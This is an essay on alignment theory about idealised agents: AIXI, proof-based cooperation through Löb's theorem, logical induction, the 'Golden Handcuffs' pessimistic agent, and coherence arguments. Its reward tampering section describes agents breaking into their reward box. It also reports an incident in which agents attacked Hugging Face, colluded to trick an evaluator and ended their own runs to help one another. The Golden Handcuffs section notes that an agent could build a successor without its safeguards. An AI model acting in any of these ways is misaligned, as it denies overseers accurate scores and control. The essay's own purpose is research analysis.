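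Shannon's account of perfect play in chess gave engineers a definition of a good move and a procedure they could simplify. That was valuable, but Deep Blue was fairly close to the ideal in structure, because its designers kept the search through possible moves and the working backwards from the resulting positions. So chess is good evidence that a theory can help people who build a system based on it, but weaker evidence that it can help with systems that people didn't design that way.

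The strongest chess engines described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) still search, but use neural networks to evaluate positions. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) cites work by Ruoss and colleagues, who trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to approximate a strong engine. The transformer reached grandmaster strength without search. Shannon's theory still defines what its moves should achieve, but explains very little about how the network chooses them.

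The choice of example also matters. With unlimited computation, a program can sort a list by trying every possible order until one is sorted. For 20 items there are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders, while a good sorting method needs fewer than a hundred comparisons. The exhaustive method makes clear what "sorted" means, but it helps little in finding the good method.

In AI, Soares's question does point to a real gap. A brute-force learner such as AIXI can maximise a score that arrives from outside, because it only needs its hypotheses to predict that score. To fill the universe with diamond, it would have to identify the carbon atoms within a hypothesis, and keep identifying them after it learned that atoms are made of smaller particles. In 2015 nobody could write such a program, even for the Jupiter-sized computer.

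One commenter on Soares's post thought this problem came from the idealisation. AIXI can use a single, maximally detailed model of the world, which raises the question of what happens to "carbon" when that model changes. An agent with limited resources would keep several models and switch between them, and it would have to link them in order to work at all. On this view, ordinary AI research would solve the problem as a side effect.

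Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, thought that useful AI would be a mass of approximations too complicated for formal analysis. Soares replied that people could have said the same of the hand-written "expert systems" of the 1970s, until Judea Pearl and others replaced many of their ad hoc rules with a proper theory of probabilistic reasoning. Cannell answered that the theory had taken over only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks finally replaced expert systems nearly everywhere.

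In his reply about expert systems, Soares also imagined asking a programmer from the future how their AI models the world. He strongly expected the programmer to be able to explain the algorithm, but wondered if Cannell expected them to say that nobody knows, because it's just a big neural network that they trained for a long time. Eleven years later, the second answer is much closer to the truth. People built systems that can talk sensibly about both diamonds and quarks without first solving the problem in principle. Soares could fairly reply that this is the outcome he feared, since his post begins by arguing that it is dangerous to build powerful AI without understanding why it works.

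### Programs that cooperate by proof

A result about the Prisoner's Dilemma allows a cleaner test, because we know exactly how limited computation affects it. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code before they choose. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Two copies would then cooperate, and no other program could exploit them, but a stray comment in the code of one would make them betray each other.

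FairBot is a less fragile program. It searches for a proof, in a standard formal system called Peano arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and it cooperates if and only if it finds one. It's hard to see what two FairBots would do, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. One might expect both to search forever or stop without finding a proof. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, writes that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try the question without hints, and that all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first.

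The two FairBots cooperate. Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and four colleagues proved this using a theorem of Martin Löb's. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ has a proof in Peano arithmetic". By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic can prove $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ (if $\varphi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$ is true), it can also prove $\varphi$ itself. Levine gives the argument, which runs as follows:

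1. Let $\varphi$ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".
2. Suppose $\varphi$ had a proof. Each FairBot goes through all possible proofs, so each would eventually find that the other cooperates, and would cooperate too. Then $\varphi$ would be true.
3. Step 2 is only about how two known programs run, so Peano arithmetic can reproduce it. It therefore proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$.
4. By Löb's theorem, it also proves $\varphi$.
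5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

This argument depends on Löb's theorem, whose proof uses self-reference. We construct a sentence $\psi$ equivalent to "if $\psi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$". If $\psi$ had a proof, Peano arithmetic could prove that it did, and could combine the two facts into a proof of $\varphi$. So $\Box\psi\to\Box\varphi$. We assumed $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$, which gives $\Box\psi\to\varphi$. But this is equivalent to $\psi$, so we have proved $\psi$. Therefore $\Box\psi$ holds, and $\varphi$ follows without either program having to assume it.

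FairBot is also safe from exploitation. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements about these programs, FairBot will never cooperate with an opponent that betrays it.

The original FairBot may search forever, so it is an ideal in the same sense as AIXI. Critch gave it a limit. His FairBot$_k$ considers only proofs of up to about $k$ characters and defects if it finds none. If $k$ is too small for any useful proof, two of these programs betray each other. To show that they cooperate when $k$ is large, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$, such as "two copies of FairBot$_k$ cooperate", and let $\Box_n$ mean "has a proof of at most $n$ characters". Then, for any computable $f$ that grows fast enough,

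$$\vdash\forall k\,\bigl(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\to p(k)\bigr)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\vdash\forall k>\hat k,\ p(k)$$

for some threshold $\hat k$, where $\vdash$ means "the formal system proves". Part of the reason this works is that a proof about FairBot$_k$ has to mention $k$, but writing $k$ down takes few characters. The number $10^{100}$ has only 333 binary digits. As the limit grows, the room for a proof therefore grows much faster than the cost of stating the limit. Critch's result also covers programs with quite different code, as long as each cooperates when it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

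Critch showed that a threshold exists, but not how big it is. Nobody knows whether two programs would need to search proofs of a thousand characters or of more characters than there are atoms on Earth. Levine lists this as an open problem, and asks how much longer the proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem can be than the proof of its premise. If it is only polynomially longer, with known constants, we could calculate how much computing power cooperation requires. He also asks for someone to verify one of the conditions of Critch's theorem in a specific formal system, so even the existence result needs a little more work.

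In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked much of this theory in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Some of their results about what the programs do assume an answer to an open question about proof length, and they state that assumption as a condition in the theorems.

The FairBot result is a good example of theory that still holds away from the ideal. With a single counterexample, it disproves the common belief that rational players of a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma must always betray each other. But it would predict what two real AI systems will do only if they had access to each other's workings and acted on what they could prove. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an AI system can often only ask another one questions from outside. Even for systems that satisfied the assumptions, we would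 still need the threshold.

### Beliefs about things one hasn't worked out

If a FairBot runs out of time, the only result is that it found no proof. A more useful program might conclude that its opponent will probably cooperate, which requires probabilities that allow for logical uncertainty.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI developed in 2016, is the best-known attempt to supply them. It works like a stock market in mathematical sentences, where a share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence, which represents its degree of belief, while a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time (loosely, whose computing time doesn't grow too fast as the days go by) can make unlimited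 profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

For example, suppose the reasoner always sets a price of 0.2 on sentences saying that a particular digit of $\pi$ is a 7, when the digit is too far along to calculate in time. If the digits behave as though random, a trader who sells shares in those sentences gains 0.2 nine times out of ten and loses 0.8 otherwise, an average profit of 0.1 per share. The trader could do this forever, so the reasoner isn't a logical inductor. To be one, it would have to move its prices towards 0.1, the probability a sensible person would give if they hadn't worked out the digit.

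This is an advance on a theory in which agents know every consequence of their beliefs. Garrabrant's group also gave an algorithm that meets the definition, so a logical inductor, unlike AIXI, is computable. But the algorithm is far from practical, because each day it has to account for a growing list of possible traders and find prices that stop them all from profiting. The guarantee is also about the long run. The traders' profits have to stay below some limit, but the limit can be enormous, and the definition doesn't ensure that the price of a particular sentence is reasonable on a particular day.

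When a language model outputs a probability of 70% for a conjecture, logical induction gives us a clearer idea of what would make that number a good one, even if the model isn't close to a logical inductor. This is the kind of help that Soares hoped for from deconfusion. We can't use logical induction to infer how the model arrived at the number or whether to trust it.

### An AIXI that is afraid of novelty

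*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses theory about ideal agents much more ambitiously, to design a safety mechanism. It starts with a version of AIXI and adds one or more mentors, such as trusted human operators. Plain AIXI might do itself irreparable damage while exploring, or get high rewards in a way its designers would hate.

They address both by making the agent pessimistic. The true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it has little left to gain and a great deal to lose. If it believes there is a probability $p$ that it will get $-L$ from now on, the value it expects is at most

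$$1-(L+1)\,p$$

on a scale where 1 is the best possible. Whenever the value of its best plan falls to $-1$ or below, a mentor takes over. With $L=999$, a 1-in-500 chance of disaster is enough.

The agent becomes wary of new situations in particular because of the hypotheses in its prior. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened. On one computable hypothesis, the world carries on as before until $E$ first occurs, and then every reward is $-L$. Experience can't count against this hypothesis, since $E$ has never occurred. If a short program can recognise $E$, the hypothesis is simple and has a fair amount of weight. The agent would then expect a terrible future if it brought about $E$, so it avoids actions that would do so.

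Ebtekar and Cohen prove two main results. The agent hands over to a randomly chosen mentor from time to time, less and less often, and by learning from them it eventually does about as well as the best mentor or better at almost every step. They also prove that if

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$, and $C$ is a constant, then the agent will never bring about $E$ until one of the mentors has done so. Nobody needs to tell the agent what $E$ is. If the mentors never cause a catastrophe that a short program could recognise, the agent won't cause one either.

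These guarantees are strong, but their numbers are discouraging. If it takes 100 bits to describe a catastrophe, $L$ must be at least $10^{30}$, and the proven limit on how many times the agent will call a mentor out of fear is larger than $L$. The true number might be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that nearly always asks for help. Exploration also fades slowly. On the proof's schedule, an agent that mostly cares about the next hundred steps would still follow mentors about 70% of the time after a million steps, and it would take around a trillion steps for this to fall to 4%.

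The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may never attempt something that none of its mentors could achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the agent could build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

They think this is relevant to real AI because large neural networks seem to be biased towards simple explanations. AIXI's prior is an extreme form of the same bias, so they regard AIXI as an idealisation of such networks. They cite recent research suggesting that deep learning may work as well as it does because it approximates Solomonoff induction. If so, they write, it may be feasible to build Golden Handcuffs with existing machine learning methods. They haven't tested this, and the agent in their proofs is not computable.

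Nobody has proved that the safety result for the ideal agent carries over to a trained network. The proof needs the agent to give some weight to disasters it has never seen, and a network could match Solomonoff induction very closely in its ordinary predictions without doing this. If it has only ever received rewards between 0 and 1, it may learn to predict only rewards in that range. Engineers might be able to train it to be pessimistic, and Ebtekar and Cohen point to work that has done this in another setting, but its safety would then depend on how well that training generalises to new situations. This is almost exactly Dewey's worry that an approximation may lose the properties that made the axioms attractive.

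### Did the theory predict reward tampering?

Reward tampering, where an AI system interferes with whatever determines its score, is probably the best candidate for a successful prediction from ideal models. Soares argued clearly in 2015 that if a brute-force learner gets its scores from a breakable box, its best plan is very likely to open the box and alter it so that it always gives the top score. Ebtekar and Cohen cite similar arguments from as early as 2011.

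Real systems have since done things that look much like this. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. In their summary, the agents were working together to trick the evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. This is close enough to a learner tampering with its own reward that the people who made the earlier arguments deserve some credit, though it isn't quite the same.

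It's less clear that they needed AIXI to make these predictions. Soares's own post describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. One resulting design used the circuit board as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The algorithm had no beliefs and made no plans. To predict tampering, we only need to assume that some process favours whatever scores highest, that tampering scores higher than honest work, and that the process can find a way to tamper.

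AIXI was useful because Hutter had specified it completely, and *Unbounded analysis* calls it a watershed for that reason. When somebody pointed out that AIXI would try to seize its own reward channel, nobody could reply that they had meant something else. AIXI also reasons as well as its definition allows, so its tampering can't be due to a mistake that a cleverer system would avoid, which an experiment with a weak system couldn't have shown.

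The ideal model is a poor guide to when tampering will start. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step, while breaking into the box takes 10 steps without reward and then earns 1 per step. Over $n$ steps, honest work earns $0.8n$ and tampering earns $n-10$, so tampering earns more only if $n$ is above 50. An agent that looks 40 steps ahead will work honestly, while one that looks 100 steps ahead will break into the box. A trained network may not plan to get reward at all, since training only reinforces whatever behaviour was rewarded. People have to test a given network to know whether it would tamper.

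### The objection to reasoning from the limit

Some AI safety researchers think it's a mistake to rely so much on reasoning about agents with unlimited abilities. Such reasoning can make a partial safeguard look worthless because a perfect adversary would get around it, even though real adversaries have limits. Computer security experts spend most of their time making attacks harder without ever making them impossible. The same reasoning can also make progress look unnecessary, if one assumes that future systems will be extremely good at everything, including defence. The outcome would still depend on whether attack or defence is ahead, and we can't work that out by assuming that both are unlimited.

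These critics also object that researchers studying a hypothetical superintelligence can't run it, so they get very little feedback on whether they are making progress. The researchers may also overlook dangers that come earlier. A system that is superhuman only at designing biological weapons could be an existential danger while being hopeless at most other things. The critics accept that thinking about an all-powerful agent can be useful, but don't want every research agenda to be based on it.

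The best reply is that MIRI's argument uses unlimited computing power to test designs, not to forecast what real systems will have. If a design does something terrible even with unlimited computation, more computation won't fix it, and people need a different design. *Unbounded analysis* also warns that an idealisation can remove the problem that needs solving. For instance, an agent with unlimited computation could check a successor by simulating it exactly, but only if the successor were smaller than the agent, and the difficulty was how to trust a more capable successor. In such cases, the page advises saying exactly what the idealisation left out and demanding a solution that includes it.

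The reply works better for warnings than for guarantees. If a flaw remains even with unlimited computation, people can't expect more computing power to fix it, although a weaker system may not show it yet. A proof that an ideal agent is safe, like the one for Golden Handcuffs, gives much less assurance about a system that only approximates that agent. The case for working only on paper has also weakened. *Unbounded analysis* defends it partly by arguing that current AI algorithms are often poorly suited to demonstrating the problems expected of advanced agents. A reader has since added that "current" there refers to a decade ago, and that nobody can still make this claim with confidence.

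## Does the pressure to perform well push AI systems towards the ideal?

Theory about ideal agents would be more useful if AI systems became more like those agents as they improved. In the Arbital wiki page *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that they will, at least in how they behave. An agent with conflicting preferences will waste money, time or whatever else it values, so its developers, its training and perhaps the agent itself will tend to remove the habits that cause the waste. He expects that by the time an AI system is powerful enough to matter, people won't be able to predict where it will be inconsistent.

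### What inconsistent choices cost

Imagine somebody who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. They start in Berkeley and pay $50 for a taxi to San Francisco, another $50 to go on to San Jose, and another $50 to get back to Berkeley. They have spent $150 to end up where they started, and they may be ready to go round again. No single trip looks foolish, and the round trip is a clear loss only because the traveller also consistently prefers having more money, or the things money can buy.

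Few people have preferences as obviously circular as this, but most make the troublesome choices in the Allais paradox, a subtler case. In Yudkowsky's version, half the subjects choose between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million, and most take the certain million. The other half choose between a 10% chance of $1 million and a 9% chance of $5 million, and most take the 9% chance.

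No utility function fits both choices. Let $u(1)$ and $u(5)$ be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, and let getting nothing have a utility of 0. Somebody who prefers the certain million must have

$$u(1)>0.9\,u(5)$$

Multiplying both sides by 0.1 gives

$$0.1\,u(1)>0.09\,u(5)$$

so the same person ought to prefer the 10% chance of $1 million to the 9% chance of $5 million.

Yudkowsky shows how this could cost somebody two cents. Two ten-sided dice give a number from 00 to 99, and a switch determines the prize. If the switch is set to A, you win $1 million on any number from 90 to 99. If it's set to B, you win $5 million on any number from 91 to 99. The switch starts at A. You prefer the 9% chance of $5 million, so you pay a cent to move it to B. Then somebody rolls the first die, which gives the tens digit. Unless it's a 9, you win nothing either way. If it is a 9, A now gives you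 $1 million for certain and B gives you a 90% chance of $5 million. You prefer the certain million, so you pay another cent to move the switch back.

You would have done better to leave the switch alone, whatever the dice showed. Nine times out of ten you paid a cent for nothing, and one time in ten you paid two cents to get back to the gamble you started with. You lose 1.1 cents on average.

You could avoid the loss without changing your preferences, though. If you foresee that you will want to switch back, you won't pay the first cent. Philosophers have long raised objections like this to money pumps. In *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, Levy (2014) argues that parallel objections also work against a newer kind of money pump that seemed likely to avoid them. These objections are a serious problem for anyone who wants to prove that such preferences are irrational. They are less of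 a problem for Yudkowsky, because an agent that leaves the switch alone is behaving, in this situation, like an agent with consistent preferences.

### From avoidable losses to apparent coherence

The whole argument has four steps:

1. If no consistent set of probabilities and utilities fits an agent's choices, then in some situations it will give up something it values for no gain.
2. Strong and general optimisation removes such losses when a better alternative is cheap to find.
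3. If people can predict a particular inconsistency in advance, a better alternative must be cheap to find.
4. Therefore people won't be able to predict any particular, significant inconsistency in a highly optimised agent.

The second step can work even if the agent knows no decision theory. Its programmers may notice the taxi bill. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned more reward, would favour a policy that kept the $150. An agent that can modify itself might see that it keeps losing money and try something else.

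Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that the agent will be perfectly rational, because he thinks that would take far too much computation. Suppose $A$ is a mathematical theorem and $B$ is a lemma that makes it much easier to prove. Even a very advanced agent might give $A$ a probability of 40% and a moment later give "$A$ and $B$" a probability of 60%, because the mention of $B$ suggested a proof. Since "$A$ and $B$" can't be more probable than $A$, somebody who saw both answers could call the agent incoherent.

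He considers two ways to allow for such cases. The first is to suppose that advanced agents will strictly obey some version of Bayesian reasoning that takes account of limited computation and logical uncertainty. He finds this quite plausible, but admits that a description of this version is largely missing. He therefore rests the practical conclusions on the weaker claim in step 4, which is about what people can predict.

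A top chess engine can play imperfectly even if a club player can't predict which of its moves will be mistakes. Similarly, an AI system could seem coherent to us but quite confused to something cleverer. Step 4 compares the system only with the people watching it, so the system may still be very far from an idealised agent such as AIXI.

The weaker claim is still useful because it suggests that people shouldn't rely on a powerful AI system making a mistake they can already describe. But to predict what the system will do, we would also need to know its goals.

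Arbital also lists several ways the argument could fail. An inconsistency that does no damage might not be worth removing. Some unusual designs might not face the pressure at all, and there could be an unknown alternative to probability theory and decision theory that is better than both. Yudkowsky therefore warns developers not to rely on a system becoming coherent to make it safe unless they have further safeguards.

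### Will dangerous systems already be highly optimised?

An agent may also be powerful without having been optimised enough for the argument to apply. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* gives two reasons to think this is unlikely, either of which would be enough on its own. One is that the practical ways of making a powerful agent involve strong and general optimisation. The other is that an agent that becomes powerful enough to matter will then optimise itself.

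These reasons have different implications for timing. If developers have to optimise an agent heavily to make it powerful, it will look coherent by the time it becomes dangerous. But if the agent only optimises itself once it is already powerful, it will be dangerous before it is coherent. That period might be short, but the agent could still do irreversible harm during it.

A commenter in a forum debate about the argument wrote that Yudkowsky had explicitly given this premise a probability of 75%. A copy of the page on GreaterWrong words the premise as a probability but gives no number, so the figure rests on the commenter's word. If it's right, Yudkowsky thought there was a one in four chance that the agents that matter won't be highly optimised. Another participant would have put the probability above 95%, since nobody is going to stumble on a powerful agent at random, but added that they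 didn't understand what "optimised" meant.

Yudkowsky describes one scenario in which the premise is false. People put an enormous amount of computing power into known algorithms, get a powerful system, and somehow prevent it from modifying itself or creating other agents. He thinks preventing this would be the harder part.

Large language models fit the first half of this scenario fairly well. Companies made them more capable largely by applying known methods on a much larger scale. In a written dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he had once focused on recursive self-improvement, where an AI system repeatedly makes itself better at improving itself, as the way that AI could advance quickly. He had missed the more boring possibility that people could make progress by using 10,000 specialised chips on a problem. He still thought that once AI was advanced enough, self-improvement would take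 it much further.

Ngo argued that if deep learning had made self-improvement less central than Yudkowsky expected, another surprise could similarly weaken his claims about how advanced AI will pursue goals. Yudkowsky agreed that another surprise was possible, but compared expecting a helpful one to expecting to win the lottery.

However, calling a language model "known algorithms" is misleading. Its developers know the training algorithm, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well, but the network itself is heavily optimised. The aim of that optimisation matters more.

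Language models first learn to predict text, which puts little pressure on them to develop consistent preferences of their own. If the people who wrote the text make the inconsistent choices that most people make in the Allais paradox, a model that predicts them well will reproduce the inconsistency. The training pushes hard towards accurate prediction, but it doesn't penalise a character in the text for wasting $150 on taxis.

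Reinforcement learning is closer to the kind of pressure Yudkowsky's argument depends on. When developers reward a model for finishing a program, it will tend to get less reward if it keeps undoing its own work. This pressure is strong where developers have set tasks and scored the results, and probably much weaker elsewhere.

Developers also aren't keeping AI systems away from the creation of other agents, since AI now does a growing part of the research that produces its successors. Language models therefore fit Yudkowsky's exception poorly, and the fit is getting worse. But as long as people decide what the successors are for, this research will make them more coherent only where that improves the results people measure. It's also doubtful that language models' training is general enough to remove every inconsistency that people could predict.

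### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Rohin Shah objected that we can't use the argument to determine whether an AI system will have goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* briefly reconstructs his reasoning. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed. So we can't infer that a system is pursuing a goal from the fact that its behaviour maximises a utility function.

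It's easy to construct such a function for any system. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ the system's next action, and define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the system would take action }a\text{ after history }h\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The system gets 1 at every step, which is the maximum. This also works for a robot that only twitches at random, and for the taxi passenger, who may like going round in circles. If any history of travel could be what the passenger wants, nobody can show that the passenger is incoherent, and "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent" is true of everything.

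The comment's author accepts that this is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. According to one recent reply to Shah, training provides that connection. An AI system could in principle strongly prefer histories that include circular trips, but training that scores the outcome would soon remove that preference, because the trips cost money and earn nothing.

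An earlier reply made the same idea more precise by grouping together all histories that no optimisation process is likely to tell apart. The exact order of a robot's twitches makes no difference to any developer, training method or rival, so every order belongs to the same group. A utility function that has to give one value to a whole group can't reward the robot for twitching in exactly the order it did. With this restriction, some behaviour really is incoherent.

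Shah answers that replies of this kind rely on facts about how people build AI systems. He thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems, but he doesn't think the theorem gives us any reason to expect it. He asks readers to imagine a world without chance, where an AI system can foresee everything. In such a world, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require little more than that if the system chooses $A$ over $B$ and $B$ over $C$, it also chooses $A$ over $C$. It would be very strange if that alone implied that AI is dangerous.

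He seems to be right about this. What remains of Yudkowsky's argument is the empirical claim that training on outcomes makes a system's choices consistent with respect to those outcomes, and that may be all he needs. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* criticised his use of coherence arguments, but its author later said that comments from Shah and another reader had pointed to a more favourable interpretation, and that he would add caveats to the criticism or leave it out.

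Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that the pressure to perform well makes agents more goal-directed as well as more consistent. She expands on this in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). Suppose a creature doesn't mind whether it buys a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. It might buy one for fifteen and later sell it for ten. If it becomes more consistent, it will most likely settle on a price of about twelve. It is much less likely to come to want one particular sequence of red and blue balls, or something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin. Once it has settled on a price, it will waste fewer balls and pursue them more effectively.

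This is a good reply to the example of the twitching robot. Such robots are possible, but an AI system that starts out caring about money or points is unlikely to turn into one as it is made more consistent. But the reply assumes that the system has something like preferences to begin with.

Ngo questioned how anyone would recognise coherence in a real environment. The axioms concern an agent's preferences at one moment, between gambles whose probabilities it knows. But a real system acts over time with uncertain beliefs, and we only see what it does. He considered two ways of extending the definition. The first defines preferences over the state of the world at a single moment, which rules out some sensible goals. For example, an author might want at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years, and no snapshot of the world would show whether this had happened. The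 second defines preferences over whole histories, which allows the author's goal but also allows every other goal.

Ngo also pointed out that nobody ever returns to quite the same state. The taxi passenger who gets back to Berkeley is a little older, may be sunburned, and remembers the trip. If small differences like these can matter to an agent, its choices are never truly circular. And because we can't see an agent's beliefs, we can justify nearly any action by supposing that it started with strange enough ones. Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and talk about goal-directedness instead, which is at least openly subjective.

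AI systems partly avoid this difficulty. Experimenters can restart a model from the same state and offer it a different choice each time, which they can't do with a person. Shah agreed that if we know what a system would do in situations that didn't arise, the claim that it maximises expected utility is no longer empty. But experimenters still have to decide which differences between outcomes count, and they can only do that by relying on what people find important.

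### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the first step of the argument, that incoherent agents are liable to avoidable losses. Thornley examined the theorems usually cited for this claim and found that none of them establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects a set of axioms with expected utility but does not involve losses. Results about bets that guarantee a loss constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem does concern policies that do worse than some alternative, but it assumes that the agent can already rank its options consistently.

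Thornley's main target is the Completeness axiom. An agent satisfies it if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. But an agent can lack a preference without being indifferent, even if it will choose something when it has to. If you are indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one will make you prefer it. But you may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may not give you one. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

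Agents with gaps in their preferences seem vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose you have the egg and a dollar, and somebody offers you the album in exchange. You have no preference between the two, so you might accept. They then offer you the egg alone for the album. Again you have no preference, so you might accept, which would leave you a dollar worse off than when you started.

But you didn't have to make both trades. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. You turned down the egg with the dollar, so you refuse the egg without it and keep the album, which doesn't go against any of your preferences. He shows that the policy protects an agent from every money pump for Completeness, as long as its preferences don't go in circles, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out in advance what it would do at each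 stage.

Completeness is a particularly important axiom to lose. An agent with gaps in its preferences can't be an expected utility maximiser. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but those for the axioms other than completeness assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

One critic thought Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too strictly. On a looser definition, the term covers any result showing that agents that avoid some kind of self-inflicted harm are consistent in some way, and there are plenty of those. Another critic asked how the policy differs from coming to prefer the album to the egg without the dollar. The behaviour differs because an agent that has turned down the egg and the dollar will keep the album, but one that never had that offer might take either the album or the egg. To predict such an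 agent, we would need to know what it has turned down, and sometimes even that won't be enough.

Yudkowsky had allowed for harmless inconsistencies, and preferential gaps seem to be an example. Thornley's result is therefore compatible with the claim that an advanced agent won't make visibly wasteful trades. But it invalidates the further inference that the agent has one utility function from which people could, in principle, work out all its choices. Whether training will produce preferential gaps, or preserve them if they appear, is a separate question.

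Bales rejects the argument more broadly. In Harris's summary of his paper, expected utility theory would let us predict future AI systems if they avoided exploitation, if avoiding exploitation meant maximising expected utility, and if we could predict what expected utility maximisers do. Bales argues that all three claims are false. The possibility of gaps counts against the second. One reason to doubt the first is that guarding against exploitation takes effort, and a system may not guard against kinds that it will probably never meet. A reason to doubt the third is that knowing an agent has a utility function tells us very little if we don't know what the function is.

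### Humans and other messy minds

Humans are the most capable agents that anyone has been able to study for long, and they aren't very coherent. Economists can reliably get people to express inconsistent preferences in the laboratory. This is central to *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a post by the pseudonymous author DragonGod. Humans and animals don't have permanent goals or a single fixed utility function, and DragonGod thinks deep learning is unlikely to produce agents that do. If so, much of the theory about such agents won't apply to powerful AI.

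DragonGod prefers shard theory, an account by the researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner in which values influence decisions when particular contexts activate them. Fear, play and friendship all helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but people value them for their own sake. Evolution selected for reproductive success but produced creatures that care about many things, and training might do the same to an AI system.

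DragonGod called the post low-confidence speculation and asked for experiments showing that systems become more coherent with more training. The analogy with evolution is decent evidence that optimisation can produce very capable minds without a single overarching goal. It's weaker evidence about training that lasts longer or penalises waste more directly than evolution did.

One reply was that an agent can have many contextual values and still become more coherent. A person who loves both dogs and diamonds can learn not to waste money that could have bought more of either. Such an agent will tend to resolve the conflicts it notices among its values. But it won't want to become an expected utility maximiser in every respect, because this would mean changing itself in ways that conflict with its present values. DragonGod made the same point by asking an opponent whether they would take a pill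 that turned them into a maximiser of one simple utility function.

But an agent that refuses the pill might still build a maximiser. Humans haven't made themselves much more coherent, yet they are building new kinds of minds. Another commenter argued that building a new mind is the shortest route from messy biological intelligence to a coherent agent, and expected that somebody would use less coherent AI to work out how to do it. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design an intelligent system directly. People can only find one through a search process such as training, and such processes don't seem to produce maximisers. The reply was that one can always put a mind inside a loop that generates plans and scores them against a fixed goal. That would be inefficient at first, but somebody determined enough could improve it.

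On this view, the AI systems that people build first may never become coherent, and they could be dangerous throughout the time it takes to build a system that is coherent.

### How strong is the pressure?

Most of these critics accept that there is some pressure towards coherence. AI Impacts gives roughly four conditions that have to hold before an agent makes itself more consistent. The agent has to be able to detect the inconsistency. The realistic chance of a loss has to be big enough to make the problem a priority. The agent has to respond to the loss by becoming consistent, instead of deciding that the loss must be fine because it liked each trade. And it has to be able to change its own preferences. Developers could make the agent consistent instead, but they would mainly be trying to make it do what they want. Grace concludes that the pressure exists but may often be too weak to matter.

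The taxi passenger loses $150 on every circuit, so the loss should soon show up in any process that rewards making money. The Allais switch costs 1.1 cents on average, and only if somebody offers you a very odd device. If a system in training met such an offer once in a million tasks, the loss would almost certainly be too small to distinguish from the other things that affected its score. We should therefore expect training to remove inconsistencies that cause frequent, large losses long before it removes those that cause rare, small ones.

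Consistency can also make an agent slower. A reader's comment on *Agency and Coherence*, a speculative post about how selection might favour consistent agents, compares two agents. One never makes an incoherent move and takes 1 unit of time per step. The other makes an incoherent move on 1% of steps but takes only 0.99 units per step. Suppose they race, and a single incoherent move loses the race. The faster agent wins if it makes no incoherent moves, so its chance of winning over $n$ steps is $0.99^n$. This is above one half for tasks of up to 68 steps, but only about 0.7% for a task of 500 steps.

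The pressure towards the ideal may be weak in short tasks and very strong in long ones, unless the agent can recover from its mistakes. It would also be stronger with other agents around. The post describes a population of simple creatures with random reflexes, some of which keep undoing their own work. The rest will reach useful situations more often and leave more copies. Once there are enough of them, they can start to exploit the others, which then lose far more than they would have by accident. Machine learning systems mostly train without such opponents, so the author expects the pressure on them to be weaker, but thinks it could still add up with enough training.

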